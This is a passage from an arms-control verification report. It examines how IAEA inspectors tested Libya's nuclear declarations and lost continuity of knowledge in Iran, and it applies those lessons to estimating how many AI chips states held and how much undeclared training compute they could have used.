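Physical evidence appeared to contradict one of Libya's statements, that it had never put nuclear material into a centrifuge. Inspectors found particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium on the floor of the test area, on centrifuge parts and on a mass spectrometer, an instrument for measuring isotopes. Libya said the particles had come with foreign equipment, and some evidence supported this. At least one L-1 casing had been in use in the supplier country until 1987, and most of the uranium-236 content matched what was found in that country. Uranium-236 forms when uranium-235 captures a neutron in a reactor. Natural uranium contains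 almost none, so the amount in a particle is a clue to its source.

At first Pakistan, the supplier country, provided only its own sampling data. The IAEA wrote in August 2004 that it could not finish the investigation unless it took its own samples where the contamination might have originated. In May 2005 Pakistan sent it centrifuge components, which the Agency's laboratory in Austria analysed. The results, together with further information from Pakistan and more environmental samples, were consistent with Libya's explanation. Analysing the components itself was better than relying on Pakistan's data, but the Agency still depended on Pakistan for their history.

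### Three cylinders of uranium hexafluoride

Libya declared that the network had delivered two small cylinders of uranium hexafluoride in September 2000 and a large one in February 2001. The small ones held about 25 kilograms each and the large one about 1,600. Libya also said that the original agreement had been for 20 tonnes.

The difference between the order and the delivery mattered a great deal. Uranium makes up about 67.6 percent of the weight of uranium hexafluoride. One small cylinder contained depleted uranium, so Libya had about 1,625 kilograms of the natural compound:

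uranium-235 received = 1,625 × 0.676 × 0.007 ≈ 7.7 kilograms

Even if a plant could have extracted all of it, this is less than a third of the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kilograms. The full 20 tonnes would have contained about 13,520 kilograms of uranium. With product at 90 percent and tails at 0.3 percent, as in the earlier example of an enrichment plant, the result would have been:

HEU = 13,520 × (0.007 − 0.003) ÷ (0.90 − 0.003) ≈ 60 kilograms

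That HEU would have contained about 54 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly two significant quantities. Libya had no plant that could have produced it, but an undeclared stock of feed would have been useful to anyone who later built one.

The inspectors first measured what the cylinders contained. In January 2004 they found natural uranium in one small cylinder and depleted uranium, with 0.3 percent uranium-235, in the other. By June they had established that the large cylinder contained natural uranium, so the declaration was correct.

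To find the source of the material, the Agency analysed its impurities and compared them with those of similar materials in historical databases, but found no match. It did trace the route the cylinders had travelled.

To find out whether more had arrived, the IAEA interviewed Libyan officials and members of the network. They said the parties had discussed 20 tonnes but the network had delivered only the three cylinders, which the IAEA rounds to about 2 tonnes in its closing report. Their testimony is much weaker evidence than the drum count, because both buyer and sellers might have had reasons to understate a secret sale, and nobody had the producer's delivery records.

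In September 2011, the IAEA disclosed in a safeguards report on North Korea that all three cylinders had passed through that country. The Agency considered it very likely that the natural uranium hexafluoride in the large cylinder came from North Korea and that the contents of the small ones did not. *ISIS Analysis of IAEA Safeguards Report on the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (Albright and Brannan, 2011) notes that others had discussed this link publicly before, but that the Agency had never been so direct about it.

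The finding supported Libya's account of a foreign source and also suggested that North Korea had been able to convert uranium before 2001 without declaring it. But if North Korea made the material, the Agency cannot access any production or shipping records there.

### Purchases missing from the timeline

Libya had promised a full account of its nuclear activities, but its timeline left out more than a decade of contacts with the Khan network. In early 2007, members of the network told the IAEA that the contacts had begun before 1995. When the IAEA asked, Libya said one of its senior officials had met Khan in January 1984. Khan had offered to sell centrifuge technology, and Libya had declined because it lacked the necessary staff.

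Further meetings between 1989 and 1991 led to an agreement. Libya received some L-1 designs and components in January 1991, but said that events, especially the UN embargo of 1992, had prevented it from completing the deal. Much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. Libya had few papers from these years and blamed repeated reorganisations for the loss. The IAEA instead used shipping documents, manufacturers' correspondence, interviews with network members, and statements from Iranian scientists, who had seen the equipment in Dubai and received some of it.

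Libya had also omitted its efforts to obtain designs for a heavy-water plant and other facilities. Former employees of the company that had arranged the purchase of the conversion plant disclosed these efforts. In December 2006 Libya let inspectors see two boxes of microfiches containing detailed designs for four projects. One was a pilot reprocessing plant that would have recovered about 10 kilograms of plutonium a year, more than a significant quantity.

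The inspectors traced some of the engineers who had worked on the designs in 1986. The engineers knew that the work was secret and that the facilities were for a hot, dry climate, but not who the customer was. The most sensitive parts of the designs were missing, and the numbers on the two boxes were not consecutive, so there may have been other boxes. Libya said it had received nothing else. Inspectors found no equipment or buildings connected with the projects.

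Libya may not have left out these episodes deliberately. The same person had been in charge of the programme since 1995, and the episodes all date from before then. They also concern negotiations and drawings, not hidden stocks of uranium. Still, Libya took about three years to supply the missing history, and did so only after outsiders had provided information.

Even recent documents were hard to account for. In January 2004 Libya handed over one L-2 drawing that it said came from the network. It later gave inspectors two compact disks, one with a full set of L-1 drawings and the other with similar data for the L-2. It maintained that it had never received any weapon designs in electronic form. The IAEA admitted that it was "practically impossible" to prove or disprove such a statement, since a file is easy to copy, as is an AI model checkpoint.

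The Agency also found it surprising that Libya claimed never to have assessed the weapon documents while putting so much effort into enrichment. Inspectors visited universities, military workshops and missile factories, some of which they had identified from Libya's declaration of its missile programme. They found no sign of work on a weapon and concluded that Libya could not have made the components. By 2008, however, they knew that members of the network had held more weapon information than Libya had handed over, some of it on computers.

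### Removing the evidence

The United States and Britain wanted the sensitive equipment out of Libya quickly. For the IAEA, the equipment was also evidence of what Libya had bought, who had made it and whether anyone had used it. The Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over UN role in Libya* (January 2004) described a dispute over who should be in charge. According to the Southeast Missourian's *Agreement reached on dismantling nuke program*, the IAEA thought Libya had been nowhere near producing a weapon, while the United States and Britain thought it had got further than the IAEA realised.

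On 19 January Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, met American and British officials in Vienna, and they agreed that the IAEA would handle verification while the two governments moved the equipment and materials. Inspectors inventoried and sealed the items, and American and British personnel then removed them under IAEA supervision. In a note to its member states that month, the IAEA (2004) reported that the removed items remained under its seal.

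The weapon documents were sent to the United States at the end of January, also under seal. The centrifuges and related equipment followed between late January and early March, and the irradiated uranium targets in April. By May the Agency was describing the arrangement more cautiously, writing that several items were under seal and that all the centrifuge equipment remained available for examination.

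The inspectors had not finished examining the equipment when it left Libya. In May they were still working out which L-2 parts had reached the country, and in August they were analysing the full inventory in the United States. They could no longer re-examine the crates where they had first seen them. This probably mattered little for the L-1 machines, since Libya had already moved them from their original site in 2002. The Agency did not attribute any of the questions it left open in 2008 to the removal, and most of them were about lost papers and unidentified suppliers.

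The arrangement made the IAEA dependent on the United States for access to the evidence. The United States was not a neutral custodian, because it had its own view of how far Libya had progressed. Inspectors could use the seals to check that nobody had tampered with the items, but they still needed American permission to visit them.

### "Consistent" and "not inconsistent"

In February 2004 the IAEA reported what Libya had failed to declare. In May it listed the matters still open, including the source of the uranium hexafluoride, the enriched particles and the history of the weapon work. By August it thought Libya's account appeared consistent with the available information, but it was still investigating purchases of uranium hexafluoride and of conversion and enrichment technology. The follow-up took another four years.

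The IAEA graded Libya's statements in its closing report of September 2008. "Consistent" meant that a statement was consistent with itself, with the Agency's findings and with all other available information. "Not inconsistent" meant that the Agency had too little information to confirm the statement but nothing credible to contradict it. The Agency noted that it was less confident in the second case.

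| Libya's statement | Main evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| It imported 2,263 tonnes of yellowcake | Producers' documents, drum count, samples | Consistent |
| It never acquired a capability to make uranium hexafluoride | Equipment, manufacturers, a middleman's former employee | Consistent |
| It received L-2 parts but no rotors | Equipment, payment and shipping records, network members | Consistent |
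| Enriched particles came from foreign equipment | Components from Pakistan, environmental samples | Consistent |
| It had no working centrifuge by 1992 | Old parts, samples, interviews | Not inconsistent |
| It never completed the 1991 deal with Khan | Shipping papers, network members, Iranian scientists | Not inconsistent |
| The network delivered only about 2 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride | Interviews | Not inconsistent |
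| It did no work on a weapon design | Site visits, interviews, assessment of Libyan industry | Not inconsistent |

For most of the statements rated "consistent", inspectors had both the physical items and information from the people who had supplied them. Chip sales records could provide similar evidence about AI hardware. The lower rating was more common when Libya said that something had not happened, or when the events were old. The Agency also used the weaker wording in its overall conclusion that Libya's statements about its nuclear programme were "not inconsistent" with the findings.

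In 2008 the Agency still had not confirmed the origin of the uranium hexafluoride, and it could not reconstruct the conversion experiments of the 1980s in detail. It did not know who had produced the microfiches or whether there were more. It was also looking for the source of about 16 kilograms of uranium compounds that Libya had bought as laboratory standards in 2002. Most of the bottles were labelled as non-nuclear chemicals. Libya named the supplier in 2005, but the authorities in the country where that company claimed to be based said the labels were false.

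The IAEA nevertheless considered the reported issues "no longer outstanding at this stage" and returned to routine inspections. It had not yet concluded that Libya had no undeclared nuclear material or activities, and said it would keep working towards that conclusion.

### The shells at Ruwagha

The fall of Muammar Gaddafi's government in 2011 made it possible to test another of its declarations. Soon after its nuclear disclosure, in early 2004, Libya had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which required it to declare all its chemical weapons to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW's *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Category 1 Chemical Weapons* reports that Libya declared nearly 25 tonnes of sulfur mustard in bulk, several thousand unfilled aerial munitions and several production facilities.

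On 1 November 2011 the new government told the OPCW that it had found what it believed to be more chemical weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Prepares for More Libya Inspections*. It formally declared them on 28 November. *OPCW Inspectors Verify Newly Declared Chemical Weapons Materials in Libya* (OPCW, 2012) reports that inspectors confirmed the new declaration in January 2012 and identified other finds, mainly artillery shells, as chemical munitions. All the newly declared material was at Ruwagha, the desert depot that also held the mustard from the 2004 declaration.

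The newly declared quantity was small. The Arms Control Association's *Libya Finishes Destroying Mustard Agent* gives 26.3 tonnes as the new total for Libya's most serious category of chemical weapons. The OPCW's *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Bulk Sulfur Mustard Stockpile* (2013) puts the mustard loaded in projectiles, bombs and bomb cartridges at 1.6 tonnes. The remaining 24.7 tonnes match the "nearly 25" of 2004, so the filled munitions appear to account for almost all the increase. The OPCW's January 2012 announcement had described the newly declared mustard as not loaded into munitions, but the later figures suggest that any additional bulk stock was small.

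The omission was more serious than the tonnage suggests, because in 2004 Gaddafi's government had declared bulk agent and empty munitions but left out weapons it had already filled. The declaration was correct on the bulk stock, since inspectors who returned in November 2011 found all the declared mustard that Libya had not yet destroyed (OPCW 2011). If the shells were already at Ruwagha before 2011, inspectors had visited the depot without learning of them.

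Libya made its nuclear and chemical declarations within a few weeks of each other, and its openness to nuclear inspectors did not mean it was telling the OPCW everything. This does not prove that it also hid nuclear material, but the nuclear findings that rested mainly on interviews deserve less confidence than they seemed to in 2008. Findings based on equipment and suppliers' records are less affected. The L-2 parts came from foreign companies that inspectors could question, whereas Libya had its own chemical weapons factories, so a foreign seller's records could not have shown how many shells it had filled.

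## Iran: setting a new baseline after monitoring lapsed

In Iran, unlike in Libya, inspectors had a detailed account of the nuclear programme for five years and then lost it in stages. Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, a 2015 deal with world powers, Iran limited its enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The IAEA began monitoring these limits on 16 January 2016. Iran ended most of this monitoring in February 2021 and had the Agency's cameras removed in June 2022. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the Agency also lost track of the enriched uranium.

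Iran is the closest nuclear precedent for rebuilding a lost baseline, although the old baseline had gaps. In 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material at several locations. Even a perfect reconstruction of the early 2021 inventory would leave the questions about that material open.

### What the 2015 deal let inspectors follow

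Iran's safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, covers nuclear material. New centrifuges contain none, so the agreement does not give inspectors a running count of them. The deal added that count because a state with spare centrifuges could install them at a hidden plant. The Agency tracked the production and stocks of complete centrifuges and two key parts, rotors (the tubes that spin inside the machine) and bellows (the flexible joints between rotor sections). It also tracked heavy water, which is needed in some reactors suited to making plutonium, and uranium ore concentrate, or yellowcake.

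Cameras monitored the workshops and the stored centrifuges. One instrument measured enrichment at the main Natanz plant, and another measured flow at the heavy-water plant. Inspectors could visit the enrichment plants daily on request, and Iran provisionally applied the Additional Protocol.

For centrifuges, continuity of knowledge amounts to a running sum:

stock today = stock at the last count + machines made since − machines broken since

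The cameras let inspectors check both changes. If they miss a month's production, every later total contains the same unknown amount.

### Recordings that inspectors could not watch

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to reduce its compliance in May 2019. On 23 February 2021, Iran stopped carrying out its commitments under the deal, including the Additional Protocol. The IAEA's September 2022 report, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, describes a temporary arrangement under which the monitoring equipment kept recording and the data stayed in Iran. Inspectors could not see the recordings but hoped to use them later to restore continuity.

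Monitoring under the arrangement had a gap within months. In June 2021, an apparent attack damaged a centrifuge-parts workshop at Karaj. Iran then removed all four of the Agency's cameras there and let it install replacements in December. One of the four had been destroyed, and its footage was still missing the following January, according to a Reuters report carried by Sawt Beirut International. The IAEA (2022) could not be certain that the workshop had been idle while the cameras were gone, and it concluded that it could no longer recover full continuity of knowledge on the production of rotor tubes and bellows.

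In June 2022 the Board criticised Iran in a resolution, and Iran responded by ordering the Agency to remove the deal's monitoring equipment. Between 9 and 11 June the Agency took down 27 cameras and the two flow and enrichment instruments, and stored them in Iran under its seals. About 40 other cameras stayed in place, according to Dawn. An Iranian official quoted by EA WorldView (2022) described the disconnected cameras as "functioning outside the Safeguards", a fair description of their legal status, since the Agency had installed them for the deal.

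The lapse in monitoring did much less damage to the uranium accounts at this stage. Inspectors still had regular access to the three enrichment plants, where they counted the installed groups of centrifuges and measured the enriched uranium after operators removed it from the process. They knew which centrifuges were running at the declared plants, but not how many spares Iran had or how many more it was making.

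### What a new baseline would need

In the November edition of *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), the IAEA said that if Iran returned to the deal, the Agency would first check that the stored recordings were intact, complete and accurate, and compare them with Iran's declarations. Iran would also have to hand over all related records, and the Agency would use additional measures, including those in the Additional Protocol, to test their consistency. The Cipher Brief's *Analysis of Sept 2022 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2022) points out that the Agency would have to go through about a year and a half of video.

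Even if all of this went well, the Agency expected "considerable challenges" in accounting for the five months so far without cameras. It thought it could establish a new baseline in time, but only with some uncertainty, which would grow the longer the situation lasted. It also said it would not be able to rule out that levels of activity after June 2022 were "significantly different" from those it had observed before.

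If Iran's workshop records matched the recordings from 2021 and early 2022, inspectors would have some reason to trust the same workshops' records for the months that followed. But Iran knows which months the cameras covered, so it could have kept accurate records for those months and false ones afterwards. Cameras at a declared workshop also wouldn't reveal a second workshop elsewhere.

In 2022 Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, compared the task to a jigsaw puzzle that might have gaps, according to Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation. By September 2025 the Agency was more pessimistic. It wrote that it had lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and ore concentrate, "which it will not be able to restore" (quoted in Institute for Science and International Security, 2025).

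This is consistent with the 2022 statement that a new baseline was possible. Inspectors could still count every centrifuge Iran shows them and monitor changes from that day. The new count could be correct but incomplete, because without an unbroken record they would not know how many centrifuges there should be.

### Why rotors are harder to recover than uranium

Inspectors can check a uranium account by comparing feed with product and tails, but they have no comparable check for centrifuge rotors. A workshop's material purchases might give an upper limit on how many rotors it made, but the actual number could be well below that limit because some material ends up as offcuts and rejected tubes. The isotopes in a finished rotor also don't show how many others were made on the same machine.

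Broken centrifuges also make it harder to verify how many Iran has. In February 2021, the Agency lost access to the recordings with which it monitored the old-model centrifuges that Iran took from storage to replace failed ones at Natanz. If Iran declared that it had made 10,000 rotors, showed inspectors 8,000 and said that the other 2,000 had broken, inspectors could not tell from those figures alone whether 1,000 of the missing rotors were actually in a warehouse. They could ask to see the broken rotors, if Iran had kept them.

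Workshops are also easy to move. In January 2022 Iran told the Agency that it would make rotor tubes and bellows at Isfahan instead of Karaj. Enrichment plants are harder to move, and the Agency was still inspecting Iran's declared plants in June 2025.

### The enriched uranium after June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June the United States struck three nuclear sites. The Agency stopped inspecting when the attacks began and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety.

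The IAEA estimated that the stock on 13 June was 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, of which 9,040.5 kilograms were uranium hexafluoride. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) breaks down the hexafluoride by enrichment. The last column is the maximum uranium-235 content at the stated enrichment.

| Enrichment | Uranium (kg) | Uranium-235 at most (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 percent | 2,391.1 | 48 |
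| Up to 5 percent | 6,024.4 | 301 |
| Up to 20 percent | 184.1 | 37 |
| Up to 60 percent | 440.9 | 265 |

The 60 percent material matters most, because it is close to weapon grade and contains more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms, and the Agency estimated the other 8 from Iran's information and past operating records. Those 8 kilograms contain less than 5 kilograms of uranium-235, so the Agency knew the size of the declared stock very well on the day of the attack.

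Inspectors lost track of where the uranium was and what had happened to it. Unlike the history of rotor production, they can largely reconstruct this if they can find and measure the cylinders. The bombing has made that harder. If some cylinders burst or lie under rubble, a shortfall could mean either that Iran removed uranium or that nobody has yet recovered it.

Iran's agreement requires a special report on the affected material and plants after such an event. A new uranium baseline would naturally start from this report, which the Agency called "indispensable", according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Iran had not supplied one by November 2025. It let inspectors into several undamaged facilities under an agreement signed in Cairo that September, but ended that agreement on 20 November.

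New American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February 2026. A memorandum signed in June would have had Iran dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. President Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, according to *Text of Rafael Grossi's report to the Board of Governors and the Security Council*, published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. In September the IAEA Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council.

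In its report of 13 November 2026, the Agency still could not rule out the diversion of declared material. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* lists 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kilograms of lower-enriched uranium whose whereabouts the Agency could not verify. These figures are estimates from June 2025, and nobody has measured the stock since. The sites the Agency had been unable to inspect included a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which inspectors had planned to visit on the day the 2025 attacks began. According to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, the Agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. The Agency had recently inspected only the Bushehr power station.

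### Iran's reasons for limiting access

Iran says the Agency's loss of continuity is a direct consequence of the war. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026), Iran's ambassador, told the Board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible" and noted that the Agency had withdrawn its own inspectors for safety reasons. He argued that treaty law allows a state to suspend an obligation that unforeseen events have made impossible to perform. Iran also points out that the Agency has never reported a diversion of Iranian material.

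The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation but says Iran cannot suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The United States, Britain, France and Germany say no technical obstacle to inspections remains (The Times of Israel, *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections*). According to Grossi, the Cairo agreement dealt with practical worries such as contamination and site safety, but Iran now wants a wider political settlement before inspectors return (Asharq Al-Awsat, *We do not know where Iran's nuclear material is*). Iran, Russia and China have called for an end to hostilities and guarantees against further attacks (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*).

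Najafi's explanation fits the start of the uranium gap, since inspectors were visiting almost daily until the bombing. It fits Iran's later refusals less well, especially at undamaged sites. Iran's president had also signed a law suspending cooperation in July 2025. The explanation cannot account for the centrifuge gap, which began more than four years before the attacks, though Iran's withdrawal from that monitoring followed the American exit from the deal. No diversion has been reported, but that settles little because the Agency says only that it cannot tell whether any has occurred. The Agency could in principle request a special inspection, as it did in North Korea, but it would still need Iran to grant access.

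### Time multiplied by capacity

The IAEA's warning that uncertainty would grow with time can be made more exact. The most a plant could have produced without inspectors knowing is:

maximum unknown production = capacity × length of the gap

Heavy water production is easy to put an upper limit on, because Iran had told the Agency that its plant could make at most 20 tons a year. By November 2022 inspectors had gone without data for almost 21 months, long enough for the plant to make up to about 34 tons. If they had reliable recordings from the first part of the gap, they would lack data only for the five months after the monitoring equipment was removed, and the limit would fall to about 8 tons. It would be lower still if the plant was not always running, and satellite images showed that it had shut for maintenance that summer. Each further month without monitoring would raise the limit by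 up to 1.7 tons.

For rotors, inspectors would first have to establish the capacity of workshops where they have had no access for verification since February 2021. The consequences can also grow faster than the gap itself, because hidden centrifuges can make hidden uranium. Suppose a state secretly builds 100 centrifuges a month and starts each one at once:

centrifuges after t months = 100 × t

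months of centrifuge work ≈ 100 × t² ÷ 2

After one year the hidden plant has 1,200 machines, which have done about 7,200 machine-months of work. After two years the total is 28,800 machine-months, four times as much. For comparison, Iran International cites an outside estimate of about 22,000 centrifuges installed in Iran before the June 2025 attacks. The plant would also need uranium that is missing from the accounts, which is one reason the lost record of ore concentrate matters.

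Iran can enrich little uranium during a monitoring gap, even a long one, if it has hardly any enrichment capacity. Grossi said in October 2026 that there was no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild its damaged plants, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi rules out confirming that Iran's programme is peaceful without inspectors*. If those plants have stayed shut, they have not added to the enriched stock since the bombing. The existing 440.9 kilograms of enriched uranium are a separate problem, because Iran could have moved them within days.

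In the forged-key case, the capacity is the number of chips the two states owned multiplied by how fast each chip could compute, and the gap is 18 months. Multiplying the capacity by the gap gives an upper limit on how much undeclared training could have taken place on those chips, if investigators can establish how many there were.

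## Counting past AI chips and what they could have computed

In the forged-key example, the upper limit on undeclared training depends on how many chips the two states had, how long the chips ran and how fast they actually worked. This calculation is the AI counterpart of the capacity check on South Africa's enrichment plant, but no inspectorate has yet tried it on another state. The formulas for it come from company practice and European regulation, and much of the evidence on chip numbers comes from studies of smuggling.

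### A ceiling from chips and time

The European Commission (2025) gives the basic formula in its guidelines for companies that have to estimate their training compute under the EU's AI Act:

training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilization

As an illustration, take 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. Suppose they ran for 180 days, or 15,552,000 seconds, at 35 percent utilization:

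100,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 15,552,000 × 0.35 ≈ 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

To find the most a state could have computed, an investigator should use the highest utilization the state could plausibly have reached. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, puts the usual range for training language models at 20 to 60 percent. The table shows the totals this range gives for the same chips and dates, and compares them with OpenAI's GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to the research organisation Epoch AI.

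| Utilization | Total FLOP | Runs the size of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 15 |
| 35 percent | 5.4 × 10²⁶ | 27 |
| 40 percent | 6.2 × 10²⁶ | 31 |
| 60 percent | 9.2 × 10²⁶ | 46 |

An error of 5 percentage points in utilization is about 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or nearly four training runs the size of GPT-4. On a utilization of 35 percent, that is a relative error of 14 percent, similar to the standard error of about 16 percent in the assay of South Africa's tails. The difficulty is also similar, because a hidden training run may be small compared with everything else the chips did, just as the HEU was small compared with the tails.

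The peak speed is also uncertain because it depends on the number format. Chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the 16-bit numbers that most developers have used for training. An investigator who wrongly assumed 16-bit numbers would calculate about half the true maximum. When a chip may have mixed several formats, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the smallest one in use.

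Hardware failures are a poor explanation for a large gap. A cluster of 100,000 chips has a failure about every 30 minutes, but failures need not waste much computing. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, failures about every three hours reduced utilization by only an estimated 1 percent.

### An estimate from the model

Investigators can also start from the model that came out of a training run. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters (the numbers in its weights) on every piece of text, the approximation is:

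training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

The formula works well for ordinary language models. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, about 7 percent more, mainly because it includes the computation that relates the tokens in a text to one another. That computation grows with the length of the text, so the formula fails for models trained mostly on very long texts.

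It also fails for sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion at a time, an investigator who counts them all will get an estimate of training compute that is 15 times too high. If developers freeze part of a model while training the rest, the frozen parameters need about four operations per token instead of six.

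An investigator who obtains a model's weights can count the parameters but still needs the number of training tokens to estimate the training compute. In one of the European Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train on 3.3 trillion tokens. In another, a model with only 600 million parameters took more, 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

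Comparing the model estimate with the hardware estimate can expose a false or incomplete account. Another of the Commission's examples is a 1-billion-parameter model that used 370,000 hours of H100 time. At an assumed utilization of 50 percent, this is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. A dense model of that size would need about 108 trillion training tokens to use that much compute, three times the largest training set in the Commission's examples. Even at 20 percent utilization, it would need about 44 trillion. The Commission doesn't give the number of tokens, and there may be an innocent explanation. For example, the chips may have spent part of the time running a larger model to teach the small one. In a disputed case, investigators would ask what the chips had been doing.

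Such a comparison can detect only large discrepancies. According to Erben and colleagues, the two estimates can differ by up to a factor of two when analysts have to guess some of the inputs. They suggest treating a more than tenfold difference as evidence that a company has broken the reporting rules. A state could therefore declare one training run and hide another of the same size, and the twofold gap between the estimates would still be within the normal disagreement between the methods.

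The Commission asks companies for more precision. They may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30 percent, and must document their assumptions. In the illustration, 30 percent is about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or eight runs the size of GPT-4. That margin is much too wide to rule out a hidden run, but it is reasonable for a company deciding whether its model has crossed a legal threshold, which is 10²⁵ FLOP for the AI Act's strictest category.

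The Commission's definition of training compute also leaves out a lot of computing. If a model generates 100 samples of non-public training data and the developers keep 10, they must count the computing for all 100. But they don't have to count safety tests, failed experiments, or the training of separate models used as teachers or judges. A state could follow these rules and still leave millions of chip-hours out of its declaration. To compare a declaration with the ceiling, investigators would need an account of everything the chips did.

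### Idle time and secret use

Uranium is conserved, so a gap in a uranium balance may be material that still exists, and inspectors can look for it in places such as the tails. Computing leaves nothing comparable to sample. If a state says that its chips were idle for a month, inspectors can't distinguish that month from one of secret training unless something recorded the chips' activity at the time.

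In the illustration, the 100,000 chips had 432 million chip-hours over the 180 days. Suppose the state can account for 400 million and says the chips were idle for the rest. If they were instead running at 35 percent utilization, the other 32 million chip-hours would have been enough for about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or two training runs the size of GPT-4.

A longer accounting period does not help either, because an unused chip-hour never reappears in a later month's accounts, as uranium does when it is left in a plant's pipes one year and comes out in another.

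*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a data centre could deal with this problem while its chips are running. Scher and Thiergart, who wrote the report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, assume that the violator is a state willing to spend billions of dollars on evading detection. The data centre would keep a register of what its chips do, and inspectors would check the entries, for instance by repeating some of the work on computers that both sides trust. The operator would then have to show that too few unverified chip-hours remained for a prohibited run.

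Scher and Thiergart say most of the methods in their report need years of development. The register would also have to exist before the period in doubt, and checks on it could not depend on the compromised chips. Otherwise investigators would have to rely on job logs and on records that other equipment happened to make.

### Power, cooling and network records

Electricity records are the most promising of these, as they were in South Africa. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify AI agreements, 1,000 H100-equivalent chips draw about 1 megawatt continuously. At that rate, 100,000 would draw about 100 megawatts and use about 430 gigawatt-hours in 180 days. If a utility supplied the power, it will have billing records that the data centre doesn't control. If the data centre's operator claims that half the chips were idle for two months, the bills for that period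 should be much lower.

Power use is less helpful for working out what the chips were computing. A state could claim that busy chips were answering customers' questions when they were training a model. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to use power data to distinguish between types of work if a state is trying to disguise them. It might become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code and could learn the pattern of power use for each type of work. For a past period, investigators could rerun the declared jobs and compare their power use with the old readings, provided that the data centre still had the same chips and had kept readings more detailed than monthly bills.

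The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* proposes power meters that detect tampering and report that they have run without interruption. Separate meters would have been useful in the forged-key case, because the chips' stolen key would not have compromised the meters' readings. But the board notes that the meters could not show what the chips had computed.

Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so cooling records measure nearly the same thing as electricity records. They are still useful for detecting forgery, because an operator hiding a month of activity would have to alter both sets of readings so that they still agreed, and would also have to explain why the utility's bill didn't match them.

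Network records are better evidence of the type of work the chips did. In a large training run, groups of chips constantly exchange updates to the model, whereas answering customers' questions needs much less traffic between them. Scher and Thiergart suggest physically limiting this traffic. For example, each group of 128 chips would have fast internal connections but an external link just large enough to send and receive text. If inspectors could establish that such limits had stayed in place throughout the 18 months, they would have good grounds for ruling out a large training run across many groups, even though the attestations were worthless.

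Without physical limits, investigators would need the operator's traffic data. Cloud companies, which rent out computing, already collect much of this data for billing and monitoring performance. It is better evidence if the cloud company is independent of the developer, but Erben and colleagues point out that the two may be closely linked or even the same company.

### How many chips were there?

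The ceiling is only as good as the chip count. A physical count gives the number of chips on the day of the inspection, and investigators have to work backwards from it:

chips then = chips today − chips acquired since + chips disposed of since

Inspectors could not use the chips' own signatures for the count, because anyone with the extracted keys could make a chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler method that is already technically possible. States report where their chips are, inspectors check a random sample in person, and cameras then record any removals. This would verify that the reported chips exist, but inspectors would need outside evidence to find out whether there were unreported ones.

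Scher and Thiergart prefer to look for that evidence in the chip supply chain, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of them. The factories' output would give an upper limit on the number of chips worldwide, and sales records would show where the chips went, as suppliers' records did for Libya's centrifuge parts.

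The records must give the type of chip as well as the number. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026, shipments of the TPU, Google's AI chip, rose by about 65 percent to roughly 800,000, but their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were faster.

Rapid growth gives investigators one advantage over their nuclear counterparts. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that rate had always held, the share of all computing power sold in the most recent 18 months would be:

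1 − 2.5^(−1.5) ≈ 0.75

The early years were the most uncertain part of the American and British plutonium accounts, and they still mattered decades later. For AI chips, a large error in the early years would affect only a small part of the total. However, Scher and Thiergart noted in 2024 that millions of AI chips already existed and that, as far as they knew, nobody had tracked them centrally.

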